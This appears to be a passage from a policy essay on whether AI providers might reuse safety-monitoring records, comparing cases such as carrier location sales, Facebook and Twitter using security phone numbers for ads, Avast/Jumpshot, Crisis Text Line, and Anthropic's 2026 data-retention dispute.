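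T-Mobile's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for a Supreme Court hearing, sets out the carriers' argument. The FCC regulates phone calls much more strictly than internet access and text messages. Section 222 is one of the stricter rules, so on this view it protects a customer's location only while she is using the calling service. The emergency exception also refers to "call location information". If T-Mobile is right, a carrier that sold a customer's location would break section 222 only if she was on a call at the time.

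Judge Nathan's court rejected this reading. A phone in a pocket is still receiving the service, because the network has to find it when somebody calls. Congress wrote "call location" in the exceptions but only "location" in the definition, which suggests it meant the definition to be broader. Verizon also pointed out that the signals it had sent to find phones for its buyers were separate from the ones that keep calls working. The judges thought it would be "perverse" to give data that a carrier collects for its own use more protection than the same data collected for sale.

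The D.C. Circuit reached the same conclusion in an opinion that begins, "Every cell phone is a tracking device." Wireless Estimator's *‘Tracking device’ ruling* notes that the court also criticised the carriers for relying on an "honor system" of contracts. The privacy group EPIC, in *Multiple courts confirm carriers must protect your phone location data*, stresses that people can't avoid producing this data if they want to receive calls. Chatbot users are in a similar position with safety monitoring.

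I think the two courts have the better argument. But the Supreme Court has not decided the point, and its refusal to hear T-Mobile's case doesn't mean the justices agree with the lower courts. The Fifth Circuit cancelled AT&T's fine in 2025 without deciding the question. The statute dates from the 1990s, when few people carried a phone all day, and carriers and regulators still disagree about what it covers.

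### The emergency address database

A stricter rule applied to the National Emergency Address Database. Satellite positioning works badly indoors, and an ambulance crew can't tell from coordinates which apartment to go to. The database was meant to match the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals around a phone with a street address and an apartment or office number. The four largest mobile carriers and two emergency-call associations, NENA and APCO, agreed on the plan in 2014, and the FCC included much of it in rules published in the Federal Register (2015).

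Under those rules, carriers had to certify before using the database that they would use it and its associated data only for 911 calls, unless the law required another use. There was no exception for customers' consent, so carriers could not rely on consent to sell this data, as they had with other location data. The rules would also have kept a large map of people's home Wi-Fi equipment away from advertisers.

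The database never entered service, so the ban on other uses was never tested. APCO's *Wireless Industry Abandons National Emergency Address Database* records that the industry told the FCC on 14 February 2020 that it had abandoned the database. NENA blamed problems with supplying the information and poor results in testing. It didn't blame the ban, so the case gives little support to the claim that strict limits make safety systems too expensive to build. It also gives little support to the claim that strict limits last, because the ban never applied to a working system.

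The FCC then let carriers find callers' addresses in other ways, under rules that also dealt with privacy (FCC, 2021). These rules extend the ban to outside companies that supply the addresses, but they allow other uses with the customer's prior express consent. This exception makes the ban weaker, because consent is the safeguard that failed in the location-data case.

### Digital Rights Ireland

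After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive (2006). It required phone and internet companies to store records of who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said. Companies had to keep these records for between six months and two years. The stated purpose was to investigate, detect and prosecute serious crime, and each country defined "serious" for itself.

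In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) the Court of Justice declared the directive invalid. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime could justify storing some data. But the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime and people whose professions require secrecy. It stated a purpose at the start, but it set no objective limits on which officials could see the data or how they could use it afterwards, and it didn't require a court or another independent body to approve access.

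The judges also thought that storing and using people's data without informing them would probably make them feel they were under constant surveillance. The directive did not cover the content of communications, which counted in its favour. A law that ordered AI providers to store everybody's conversations could not be defended on that ground.

### From serious crime to shared films

Storage of communications data continued after the ruling. Governments kept or rewrote their national laws, and in later cases the Court allowed more uses for the less revealing kinds of data.

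| Year | Law or case | Data | Accepted purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Data Retention Directive | Everyone's traffic and location data | Serious crime |
| 2014 | *Digital Rights Ireland* | The same | Directive invalid |
| 2016 | *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* | Traffic and location data of a targeted group | Serious crime |
| 2018 | *Ministerio Fiscal* | Names of people who activated SIM cards in a stolen phone | Any crime |
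| 2020 | *La Quadrature du Net* | Everyone's internet addresses | Serious crime and serious threats to public security |
| 2024 | C-470/21 | Internet addresses linked to names | Any crime, including copyright infringement |

The 2024 case concerned a French system for deterring illegal sharing of films and music. Agents working for copyright owners collect the internet (IP) addresses of people who offer files on sharing networks. A public authority, formerly called Hadopi and now part of the regulator Arcom, asks internet companies which customers were using those addresses and sends those customers warnings. After repeated infringements, it can refer a customer to prosecutors, who may seek a fine of up to €1,500 for failing to secure the connection.

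This was not serious crime, and in 2020 the Court had treated the general storage of internet addresses as a serious intrusion, because an address can help reconstruct what somebody reads online. In C-470/21 it held that the intrusion is not necessarily serious if companies store the data in a way that prevents this. Fighting any criminal offence could then justify the storage. The judges added that an internet address may be the only clue to who committed an offence online, and that many offenders would go unpunished without access to it.

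The Court attached several conditions:

- Internet companies must keep names, internet addresses and other traffic data in genuinely watertight separation, and a public authority other than the one requesting the data must check this regularly.
- Officials may use the data only to identify a suspect. They may not trace what the person does online, or reveal which files the person shared except to refer the case to prosecutors.
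- Before the authority links a person to shared files for a third time, a court or independent body must approve. Software can't make this decision alone, because a series of titles could reveal someone's politics or sexuality.
- An independent body must regularly check the authority's own data system.

La Quadrature du Net, the French digital-rights group that brought the case, thought the ruling further eroded anonymity online. Its concern is understandable, because in eighteen years the accepted reasons for storing data about everyone had expanded from terrorism and other serious crimes to include the sharing of films. The Court widened the purpose by reclassifying the intrusion as less serious, and a government that wants still broader access could now make the same argument.

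But this isn't quite function creep in Koops's sense, which depends on people not noticing the change. The Court published its reasons at each step, and opponents could argue against them. It also allowed the broadest purposes only for the least revealing data, and in 2024 it imposed much more detailed safeguards than the EU's legislators had in 2006. Whether those safeguards work depends on inspections inside internet companies, which the public can't see.

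### Comparing carriers with AI providers

American carriers were covered by section 222, a statute written for their industry. They had a regulator that could demand documents and a duty to obtain consent regardless of their privacy policies. They still sold customers' location data for years, and journalists exposed the abuse before the regulator acted. AI providers have no equivalent of section 222, and the FTC's cases against them would depend largely on what they had told their customers. In Europe, the GDPR's compatibility test also applies to AI providers, but no regulator specializes in AI conversations the way the FCC specializes in communications.

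The carriers sold dozens of outside companies access to the data and barely supervised them, while there is no evidence that any major AI provider sells its safety records. If a provider reused those records internally, there would be fewer places for the data to leak, but the reuse would be harder to detect. Hutcheson's searches went through several companies and left traces in each, whereas a training team could copy flagged chats without any outsider noticing.

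Providers could adopt some of the French safeguards without waiting for a law. They could store account names, conversations and classifier scores separately, let reviewers connect them only to investigate misuse, and have an independent body check that the data stays separate. A reviewer could then judge the phishing chat without knowing who wrote it, and learn the employee's name only after deciding that the chat broke the rules.

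The reasoning in C-470/21 would be much harder to apply to the chats themselves. The Court allowed French officials to identify file sharers because a name linked to an IP address reveals little on its own. Chatbot providers already receive court demands for their logs, and a conversation about depression or debt reveals a great deal even without a name. A government that wanted to search such conversations for minor offences would therefore need a stronger justification than the one the Court accepted for file sharing.

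## What happened to security and moderation data on online platforms

Social networks and antivirus companies resemble AI providers more closely than phone companies do, because they run automated checks to protect people, hold the results on their own systems, and often need advertising income. Several have already reused security data for other purposes, as critics fear AI providers will do with safety records.

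### How a phone number reaches advertisers

Many websites offer two-factor authentication, in which a user logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, often a code sent by text message. The website needs the user's phone number to send the code. Advertisers also want phone numbers, because a number usually belongs to one person and a shop may already have it from an earlier purchase.

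Facebook's "custom audiences" tool lets an advertiser upload a list of customers' phone numbers or email addresses. Facebook matches the list against its accounts and shows the advertisement to the people it finds. It doesn't tell the advertiser who they are, but in early 2018 it still gave a rough estimate of how many active users matched.

Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook’s targeted advertising*, used that estimate to test whether Facebook was matching advertisers' lists against numbers that people had given only for security. Facebook blurred the estimate on purpose. After many trial uploads, the researchers worked out the formula:

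$$\text{estimate} = \operatorname{round}_{10}\left(\operatorname{round}_{2}(n) + \varepsilon\right)$$

Here $n$ is the true number of matching users, $\operatorname{round}_k$ rounds in steps of $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise spread evenly over 20 consecutive values. Facebook derived the noise from the list, so uploading the same list again gave the same answer.

The researchers worked around this by adding pairs of invented phone numbers that couldn't belong to anyone. Each pair changed the noise without changing $n$, and 50 invented numbers make $50 \times 49 / 2 = 1{,}225$ pairs, so they could collect 1,225 estimates for a single list. They then looked for a list on the edge of a rounding step, where one more matching user would raise the rounded count by two. A rise of two should move about a tenth of the estimates, or 123, out of the lowest value. They treated a drop of more than 90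 as a match. In trials, the method recognised all five of their own phone numbers and email addresses, and none of the invented ones.

For the main experiment, the researchers bought new SIM cards and discarded any number that already matched a Facebook user. They wiped the test phone before inserting each card and chose the strictest privacy settings on their own accounts. Then they added a new number to one account for two-factor authentication and checked every day whether advertisers could use it to target the account. Advertisers could do so after 22 days. A phone number and an email address added for alerts about unfamiliar logins became usable for targeting after 17 days.

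The team also paid for advertisements aimed at the two security phone numbers. Fewer than half of the advertisements reached the right accounts, but this was enough to confirm that Facebook had linked the numbers to those accounts and not to someone else's.

This is strong evidence that Facebook used security numbers for advertising, because the fresh numbers and strict settings leave few other explanations. It is weaker evidence of how often or how quickly this happened. Each delay was measured with only one or two contact details, and Venkatadri and colleagues warn that a positive result doesn't mean Facebook always used numbers from that source.

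The researchers also found that advertisers could reach people through phone numbers those people had never given Facebook. They put a new number beside a colleague's name and email address in a phone's address book, then let the Messenger app copy the address book. Within 36 days advertisers could reach the colleague through that number. It didn't appear even in the copy of the colleague's data that Facebook offers for download. The bank customer whose complaint ends up in a phishing prompt is in much the same position.

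### The Facebook order

In July 2019 the US government sued Facebook and settled the case on the same day. The complaint by the Department of Justice (2019) describes the screens Facebook showed people who were turning on two-factor authentication. The mobile app said they had to add a phone number "for us to text you security codes". In 2018 the desktop site said a number would let them reset a password, "find friends, and more". Neither screen mentioned advertising. Until May 2018, anyone who didn't want to supply a number had to go without the extra security of two-factor authentication.

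The settlement cost Facebook $5 billion, which the FTC (2019) called the largest penalty any company had ever paid for violating consumers' privacy. Most of the case concerned Facebook's violations of a 2012 FTC order, mainly by letting outside apps collect data about users' friends. The misuse of phone numbers was a small part of the case, and the government charged it separately as an ordinary deceptive practice. Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains that the FTC can't fine a company for a first violation, so Facebook probably wouldn't have been fined for misusing the phone numbers alone.

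The 2012 order specifically barred Facebook from misrepresenting its "collection or disclosure" of personal information. The new order covers "collection, use, or disclosure". The addition of "use" matters because Facebook never gave the security numbers to advertisers. It matched them internally, as an AI provider would if it reused its own safety records.

The new order also bans advertising based on phone numbers given for security, but less broadly than the FTC's announcement suggests. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) applies the ban only to numbers that Facebook obtained before the order took effect and that its "source tagging system" identifies as given for security. Newer numbers fall under the general rule against misleading users, so Facebook could apparently use them for advertising if it said so clearly.

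The reference to source tagging implies that, by 2019 at the latest, Facebook had records of why people had supplied many of these numbers. Labelling data by purpose, as Christakis's proposal would require of AI providers, is therefore not enough unless the advertising system also follows the labels.

Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020, according to the FTC.

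### Twitter's locked accounts

Twitter's case is closer to AI safety monitoring, because most of the data came from a check for misuse. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), about 2 million of the affected users had given a phone number for two-factor authentication, and about 37 million had given a number or email address in case they forgot their password. The remaining 104 million had given one because Twitter required it before restoring full access to their accounts. Twitter could require this when it detected suspicious activity or suspected that an account belonged to someone it had banned.

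Nearly three-quarters of the people affected had given their details to pass a safety check that they couldn't refuse without losing part of the service. The software had presumably suspected some of them wrongly.

The three groups add up to 143 million, which agrees with the government's total of "more than 140 million", though the complaint doesn't say whether the groups overlap. The complaint says Twitter misled users from at least May 2013 to at least September 2019, while the FTC says those 140 million people supplied their details between 2014 and 2019. The dates probably differ because Twitter began asking for phone numbers in 2013 but let advertisers match lists of email addresses only from January 2014, and phone numbers from September 2014.

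Twitter itself revealed the practice in October 2019, less than three months after the Facebook settlement. DW's *Twitter security phone numbers used for targeted ads* (2019) quotes the company's statement that the data "may have inadvertently been used". This could have been accidental, because a system that matches advertisers' lists against every number on file will include security numbers unless someone excludes them, though the explanation is harder to believe given that the practice lasted six years.

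In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty, about a dollar per person affected and roughly 18 days of its 2019 advertising revenue of $2.99 billion. The complaint doesn't include an estimate of how much of that revenue depended on the security data, so it is hard to say whether the practice was still profitable after the penalty.

Under the settlement, Twitter had to stop profiting from the data and tell users what it had done. It also had to offer secure login methods that didn't require a phone number, such as an authentication app or a physical key. This requirement protects users better than a promise not to misuse their numbers, because advertisers can't use a number that Twitter never receives.

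The complaint also shows how a breach of purpose limitation can come before an American court. Twitter had joined Privacy Shield, a scheme for sending European data to the United States, and so had promised to follow its principles, which included purpose limitation. The government treated breaking that promise as deception.

### Avast and Jumpshot

Security software can look at the web addresses a person visits for a good reason, such as warning them about a fake bank site. Avast, a Czech company that makes antivirus programs and browser extensions, told users that its software would block tracking and "stop anyone and everyone from getting to your computer".

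According to the FTC, Avast passed its customers' browsing records to Jumpshot, a former antivirus rival that it had bought and turned into an analytics business. Jumpshot sold the records to more than 100 companies between 2014 and 2020. Under one contract, the advertising group Omnicom would receive every click made by half of Avast's customers in six countries, and could combine those clicks with data brokers' information about the same people. Jumpshot had collected more than eight petabytes of data by 2020, according to a statement from the FTC's chair.

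Avast said an algorithm removed identifying details before the sale. But the records still contained a permanent code for each browser and could include the exact time of every visit. Suppose an online shop buys such a feed and knows from its own sales records that one customer opened a certain page at 10:03:17. The shop can find the matching row, read the browser's code, and use it to see the rest of the customer's browsing in the feed, including searches about an illness.

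The FTC (2024) alleged that Jumpshot sold data in this re-identifiable form, while Avast publicly described it as aggregated and anonymous. A law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *FTC’s Enforcement Action Against Avast Signals Increased Focus on Consumer Web Data* (2024), adds that until 2018 the privacy policy mentioned outside access only for law enforcement and service providers. Avast discussed some of its practices on its web forum, but users had to search for that information.

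The news sites Motherboard and PCMag exposed the sales in January 2020, and Avast closed Jumpshot the same month. In a 2024 settlement with the FTC, Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million, notify the users affected, and stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising. It also had to delete the data it had transferred to Jumpshot and any algorithms built from it, as Everalbum had to do with its photos. More than 100 buyers had already bought data from Jumpshot, and the deletion couldn't undo what they had learnt from it.

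Reading more carefully would have done little to protect Avast's users. They had installed the product to avoid being watched, so a vague line about sharing data would not have seemed to mean that Avast was watching them.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress, including many who are thinking about suicide. In 2018 it helped create Loris, a company that sells software to customer-service departments. Loris used data from the charity's conversations to develop tools that suggest how staff should word replies to upset customers. The charity owned part of Loris, and its chief executive, Nancy Lublin, ran both organisations for a time.

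When Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, the charity defended it with arguments very similar to those for using AI safety records more widely. It said that it removed identifying details before sharing anything, and that people had agreed to terms linked from the first message they received. It also argued that income from Loris would help pay for a free service, and that Loris would spread a useful skill, since someone who has learnt to calm desperate people can probably teach others how to calm angry people.

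The argument about consent is very weak. A person who is thinking about suicide can't be expected to study terms of service, and refusing them would have meant going without help. The financial argument is more serious, because a charity that runs short of money answers fewer messages, and some of the people it doesn't answer may die. But the charity could have asked donors for money without using the conversations, or asked people for permission weeks later, when they were safer.

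People objected that the charity had turned their worst moments into material for a commercial product. Nobody showed that Loris had identified anyone, but perfect anonymisation wouldn't answer that objection either.

Three days after the Politico article, the charity ended the arrangement and said it had asked Loris to delete the data. No regulator had ordered it to. A charity depends on donors and volunteers, who can leave quickly, and the risk of losing them may have brought change faster than the FTC did at companies whose users had few alternatives.

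### The same tool with a different list

Content moderation shows how the tools themselves can spread. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which recognises known images of child sexual abuse. The software reduces a picture to a series of numbers, called a hash, that stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture or saves it in another format. In general form, a platform that uses such a system calculates the hash $h(x)$ of each uploaded picture $x$ and reports a match if

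$$\min_{b \in B} d\left(h(x), b\right) \leq t,$$

where $B$ is a database of hashes of known abuse images, $d$ measures the difference between two hashes, and $t$ is the largest difference that still counts as a match.

The calculation is the same whatever the pictures show. If someone filled $B$ with hashes of terrorist videos or protest posters, the same code would search for those. Whoever controls the list therefore has to limit what the code searches for.

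The first major extension came in December 2016, when Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. Terrorist material is much harder to define than child abuse imagery, which is illegal almost everywhere regardless of context. A video of an execution can be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another. In 2017 YouTube's automated systems removed many videos that Syrian groups had been preserving as evidence.

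The debate over this extension was at least partly public. The companies announced it, and civil-liberties groups criticised a database whose individual entries outsiders couldn't inspect. European legislators argued from 2018 to 2021 about a law on terrorist content. The final version requires platforms to remove material within an hour of an official order but doesn't require them to use automated tools.

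Debate stopped another proposal altogether. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against hashes of known child abuse images before uploading the photos to its cloud storage. Critics said governments would demand that Apple check for other material too. Apple promised to refuse, and said it would use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. It postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022. The critics had objected to function creep before the system was in use and before any government had asked Apple to misuse it.

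### Moderation for advertisers

Platforms extended moderation to advertising for commercial reasons. In 2017 large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after their advertisements appeared beside extremist videos. YouTube tightened its rules and relied on classifiers to decide which videos could earn money. Video makers protested that the software was cutting off their income for harmless videos. Other companies, such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, sell advertisers similar judgements about web pages and videos.

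Advertisers and moderators often look for the same material, but they don't always want to treat it the same way. A moderator should leave up a sober report about a plane crash, but an airline won't want its advertisement beside it. If a platform used one score for both decisions, it might penalize serious journalism. News publishers had a similar problem in 2020, when advertisers' lists of blocked words kept advertisements away from articles about the coronavirus.

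Companies settled most of these questions through contracts and their own policies, and the people affected found out afterwards. The stakes are usually lower than with police use, since people can still watch a video that carries no advertisements. But the same practice now extends to private conversations, through the checks that keep advertisements out of some ChatGPT chats.

### What the cases have in common

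| | What people were told | Later use | How it came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | The number would deliver security codes; later also "find friends, and more" | Matching advertisers' lists | Academic experiment, 2018 | Ban on advertising with existing security numbers; part of a $5 billion settlement, 2019 |
| Twitter | Details would secure or restore the account | Matching advertisers' lists | Company's own statement, 2019 | \$150 million and a ban on profiting from the data, 2022 |
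| Avast | The software would block tracking | Sale of browsing records | Journalists, 2020 | \$16.5 million, deletion and a sales ban, 2024 |
| Crisis Text Line | Help in a crisis; data sharing in the terms | Building customer-service software | Journalists, 2022 | Charity ended the sharing within days |

A shared data store makes reuse easy. Facebook and Twitter kept users' security details where their advertising systems could match them, so they could reuse the details without transferring them. But storing data separately wouldn't have stopped Avast or Crisis Text Line, which deliberately sent their data to another company. Separate storage mainly protects against careless reuse and reuse by employees who would hesitate to ask for access.

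Three of the cases involve advertising, which brought in 88% of Twitter's revenue in 2019. Crisis Text Line carried no advertisements, but like the others it needed money and held data that somebody would pay to use. A subscription-funded AI provider can have the same motive to reuse safety records if they would improve its next model.

I think vague wording is a less important cause than it first appears. Facebook's "and more" was vague, but Twitter's prompts didn't mention advertising at all, and Avast's promises were specific and, according to the FTC, false. Vagueness probably matters more afterwards, when a company's lawyers can use it in the company's defense.

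Facebook and Twitter were both under outside supervision at the time, through FTC orders. An outside assessor also reported on Facebook's privacy programme every two years. According to the Department of Justice, Facebook didn't tell the assessor that it was more lenient with rule-breaking apps that brought in money. The 2019 order therefore requires assessors to gather their own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers say. In the phone-number case, academics with some SIM cards and a small advertising budget found what the official assessments had missed.

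AI providers would be harder to test in this way. Venkatadri and colleagues could detect the reuse because Facebook's advertising tool responded differently once it had linked a phone number to an account. Researchers could perhaps repeat the experiment with OpenAI, which also offers custom audiences, though there is no evidence that OpenAI uses security details for matching. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a flagged chat helped to train a model.

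### Where limits held

These cases are a biased sample, because reporters and regulators don't write about companies that kept their word. Suppose 100 companies earn money from advertising and also hold phone numbers collected for security, and ten of them misuse the numbers. Someone who studied only those ten would find that they all earned money from advertising, but so did the 90 that behaved well. The cases can show how reuse happens, but not how common it is, and they can't prove that any one condition causes it.

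The Facebook experiment partly avoids this problem, because the researchers chose seven sources of contact details before they knew the results. Details from five of the sources became available to advertisers. Details that advertisers had uploaded and a phone number given to WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, did not become available within a month. The five-in-seven rate can't be generalized to the industry, because all the sources fed a single company and the researchers had picked the most obvious ones.

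The WhatsApp result is the best evidence here of a company keeping such data out of advertising. WhatsApp's policy allowed Facebook to use its information for advertising, so the policy doesn't explain the result. Separate accounts may have helped, and so may scrutiny from regulators. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information about its ability to match WhatsApp users to Facebook accounts. But the researchers tested only one number on one phone and say their set-up wasn't exhaustive.

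StopNCII, a British-run service for people whose intimate pictures someone is threatening to share, is designed so that the pictures never leave the victim's phone or computer. The device calculates a hash of each picture, and participating platforms receive only the hash, which they use to block matching uploads. Neither the service nor the platforms can look at the pictures, sell them or lose them. This works because matching needs only a hash, whereas a provider that has to judge whether the bank employee's phishing email belongs to a training course needs to read the text.

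## Whether reuse weakens trust in safety monitoring

Critics of reuse often warn that if users stop trusting safety monitoring, they will leave or hide things, and monitoring that relies on reading their messages will catch less misuse. This warning combines three claims: that people trust a provider less after it reuses safety records, that people withdraw because they fear reuse even when none has happened, and that lower trust makes monitoring less effective.

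Reuse could lower users' trust, change their behavior or make monitoring less effective, and each can happen without the others. Users might resent reuse but keep using the service. A company might refuse to send data to a provider it trusts because a contract with its own customers forbids it. If distrust drives away only harmless users, monitoring may catch as much misuse as before.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

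Anthropic's 2026 storage rule shows how customers react to the possibility of reuse, since there is no evidence that the company reused the data. The company had been considering such a change for some time. By 2 April it had finished an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards, according to the change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks.

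On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and gave approved partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Customers of either model had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, Anthropic promised in its launch post not to train new Claude models on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. It also promised to log all human access and to delete the data after 30 days in "almost all cases".

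The promise still allowed some reuse. Anthropic said the data would help it reduce false alarms, which means studying innocent customers' text to correct a classifier. Most customers would probably accept this as a safety purpose, but some people feared much broader reuse. In *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a thread lebovic started on the forum Hacker News, one commenter imagined a classifier that flagged anything written in Mandarin, which would let Anthropic keep the text for longer and search it for new machine-learning techniques. Nobody offered evidence of this, and using the techniques commercially would have broken the promise.

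The rule affected businesses with zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements but not consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), a research firm's advice to its clients, warned that using the new models voided a ZDR agreement for that traffic. Anthropic's help page included praise for the rule from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company.

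### Microsoft's restriction and Anthropic's change of course

On 10 June, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that Microsoft had kept the model out of its employees' version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Babu (2026) wrote in *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* that Microsoft's lawyers were still evaluating the storage rule and that the concerns involved customer data and confidential information. Employees could still use other Claude models, which Anthropic ran under zero data retention (ZDR).

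Microsoft did offer Fable 5 to its customers through GitHub, which it owns. GitHub (2026) left the model off by default for businesses and told administrators that turning it on meant accepting the data storage. GitHub withdrew the model on 12 June because the US government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains. Both returned on 1 July. A fall in the use of Fable 5 in June would therefore be weak evidence of lost trust.

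Other organisations also declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, did not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that "many businesses" declined to use the model, but gives no number.

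Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. It still considered the rule essential. Some of its evidence came from real attacks. The security blog rud.is (2026) notes that Anthropic had seen criminals use compromised customer accounts against the customers themselves, and had caught several only by looking at multiple requests together.

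On 19 August, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system for finding patterns without letting its staff read the text. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses store the data themselves. The Stack reported that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that the two companies had reached "the same solution".

Anthropic announced its new system on 1 September and offered eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models until the system was ready. It denied introducing the rule to train on business data, and said it had never trained on such data without explicit permission.

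The system reached public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the stored text isn't used to train models or classifiers. This is stricter than the June promise, which didn't cover classifiers.

### Why customers objected

Many customers would have objected even if they had fully believed Anthropic's promise. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and check that company's security. Rules about who may read confidential material apply regardless of what the reader does with it afterwards, and stored data can leak or end up in court.

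CX Today goes further and reports that storing proprietary data would have violated the GDPR. That seems too broad, because the GDPR lets companies use outside firms to store personal data under suitable contracts. But some customers had promised their own clients more than the law requires, and those promises could rule out Fable 5 even if the GDPR did not.

The storage rule explains Microsoft's decision to restrict Fable 5 better than competition does. Competition is a possible explanation because Microsoft sells its own programming tools and was already cancelling employees' licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* calls the two decisions "likely unrelated", then says that together they reflect a preference for internal tools. But if that preference had been the main reason for the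 restriction, Microsoft would have had little cause to leave every other Claude model available.

Distrust may have played some part in Microsoft's ban. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes a concern that an investigation of flagged data could expose Microsoft's information to a rival. A company can reasonably worry about this even if it trusts the rival to keep its word, because the rival's employees can't forget plans they have read.

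Forrester raised a different suspicion, about government access. It noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House order about sharing new models with the government, and said that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" were now "adjacent concepts". The order concerned access to models, not to customers' conversations, so the match is very weak evidence that the government would see those conversations. But Forrester's reaction shows how easily people can suspect a second purpose when a company stores data for safety.

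Competition probably affected the timing of Anthropic's change more than its content. OpenAI made its announcement only 13 days before Anthropic's, hardly long enough to consult more than 100 companies about a new system, and Sophia's source said the work had been under way for months. But a rival's offer of ZDR would have given Anthropic a good reason to announce its plans quickly.

The dispute therefore shows that some businesses will give up a better model to avoid having their data stored, but it doesn't separate fear of reuse from their other reasons. It is also a small example of a rule meant to extend monitoring that left some use less closely monitored. Microsoft's employees could keep using Claude models under ZDR, without the 30-day record that Anthropic wanted for comparing requests. This gap mattered less because those models were also less capable of helping an attacker.

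### How the help page changed

Anthropic edited its explanation of the rule during the dispute. The June column below is based on a copy that lebovic shared on launch day, and the October column is based on a later version from Anthropic.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for storage | "for trust and safety purposes" | "to support our safety work" |
| When staff may read text | Only after a flag for "potential serious harm" or at a customer's written request | Only through a "controlled access path", for example after a flag for "potential harm" |
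| Reviewers' tools | Prevent export, copying and downloading | Not mentioned |
| When text may stay longer than 30 days | Safety investigations and legal duties | Flags from automated systems and legal duties |

The later wording is broader. "Safety work" could include research unrelated to enforcing rules, the word "serious" was removed, and "for example" allows other reasons for reading the text. A customer who wanted firm limits on reuse would have preferred the June version.

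At least one of these edits made the page more accurate, because Anthropic's policy in June already let it keep flagged text for up to two years. The edits came before OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's September change, since a copy of the page stored in late July has the new wording. They don't show that Anthropic changed its practices, or why it changed the wording.

### Singapore's contact-tracing data

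Singapore is a better test of whether actual reuse drives people away. In March 2020 its government launched TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to record which other users were nearby, so officials could warn people who had been close to someone with Covid-19. The government later handed out small tokens that did the same. In June 2020 a minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, assured the public that the data was purely for contact tracing.

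On 4 January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the country's general law on criminal procedure. Balakrishnan admitted the next day that he hadn't thought of that law when he gave his assurance. Police had already used it to seek the data in a murder case. By then more than four million people, almost four-fifths of the population, had joined.

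On 2 February, Parliament passed a law that allowed police to use contact-tracing data only for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. Officials who misused the data could face a fine of up to S\$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The law overrode the general police power, so it protected people in a way that a minister's assurance couldn't.

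The disclosure had little visible effect on membership. Balakrishnan told parliament that a few hundred people, roughly one user in 10,000, had asked the government to delete their details in the following month. Several hundred thousand people joined in the same month.

But these figures don't show that people still trusted the system. The government had already said it would make TraceTogether compulsory for entering many public places, so people had a strong reason to join whatever they thought of the police. They could also stay registered but leave the token at home or turn off Bluetooth.

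Such quiet withdrawal could do more damage than one would expect from the membership figures, because the system records a meeting only if both people have a working device. If a share $q$ of the population carries one, and people meet at random, the system records about $q^2$ of all meetings. If that share fell from 80% to 70%, the proportion of meetings recorded would fall from 64% to 49%. The system would lose almost a quarter of its coverage after losing an eighth of its users. There is no evidence of a fall that large in Singapore. A provider that compares accounts to find coordinated misuse could also lose coverage faster than it loses users.

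### Searching and reading after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency was obtaining data that companies such as Google and Facebook held about their users. People had given the companies this data in order to use their services, so the disclosures let researchers study how people behave when they learn that their data is also used for another purpose.

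The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He chose the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. His data covered 32 months, and he looked for a break in June 2013 with a model of this kind:

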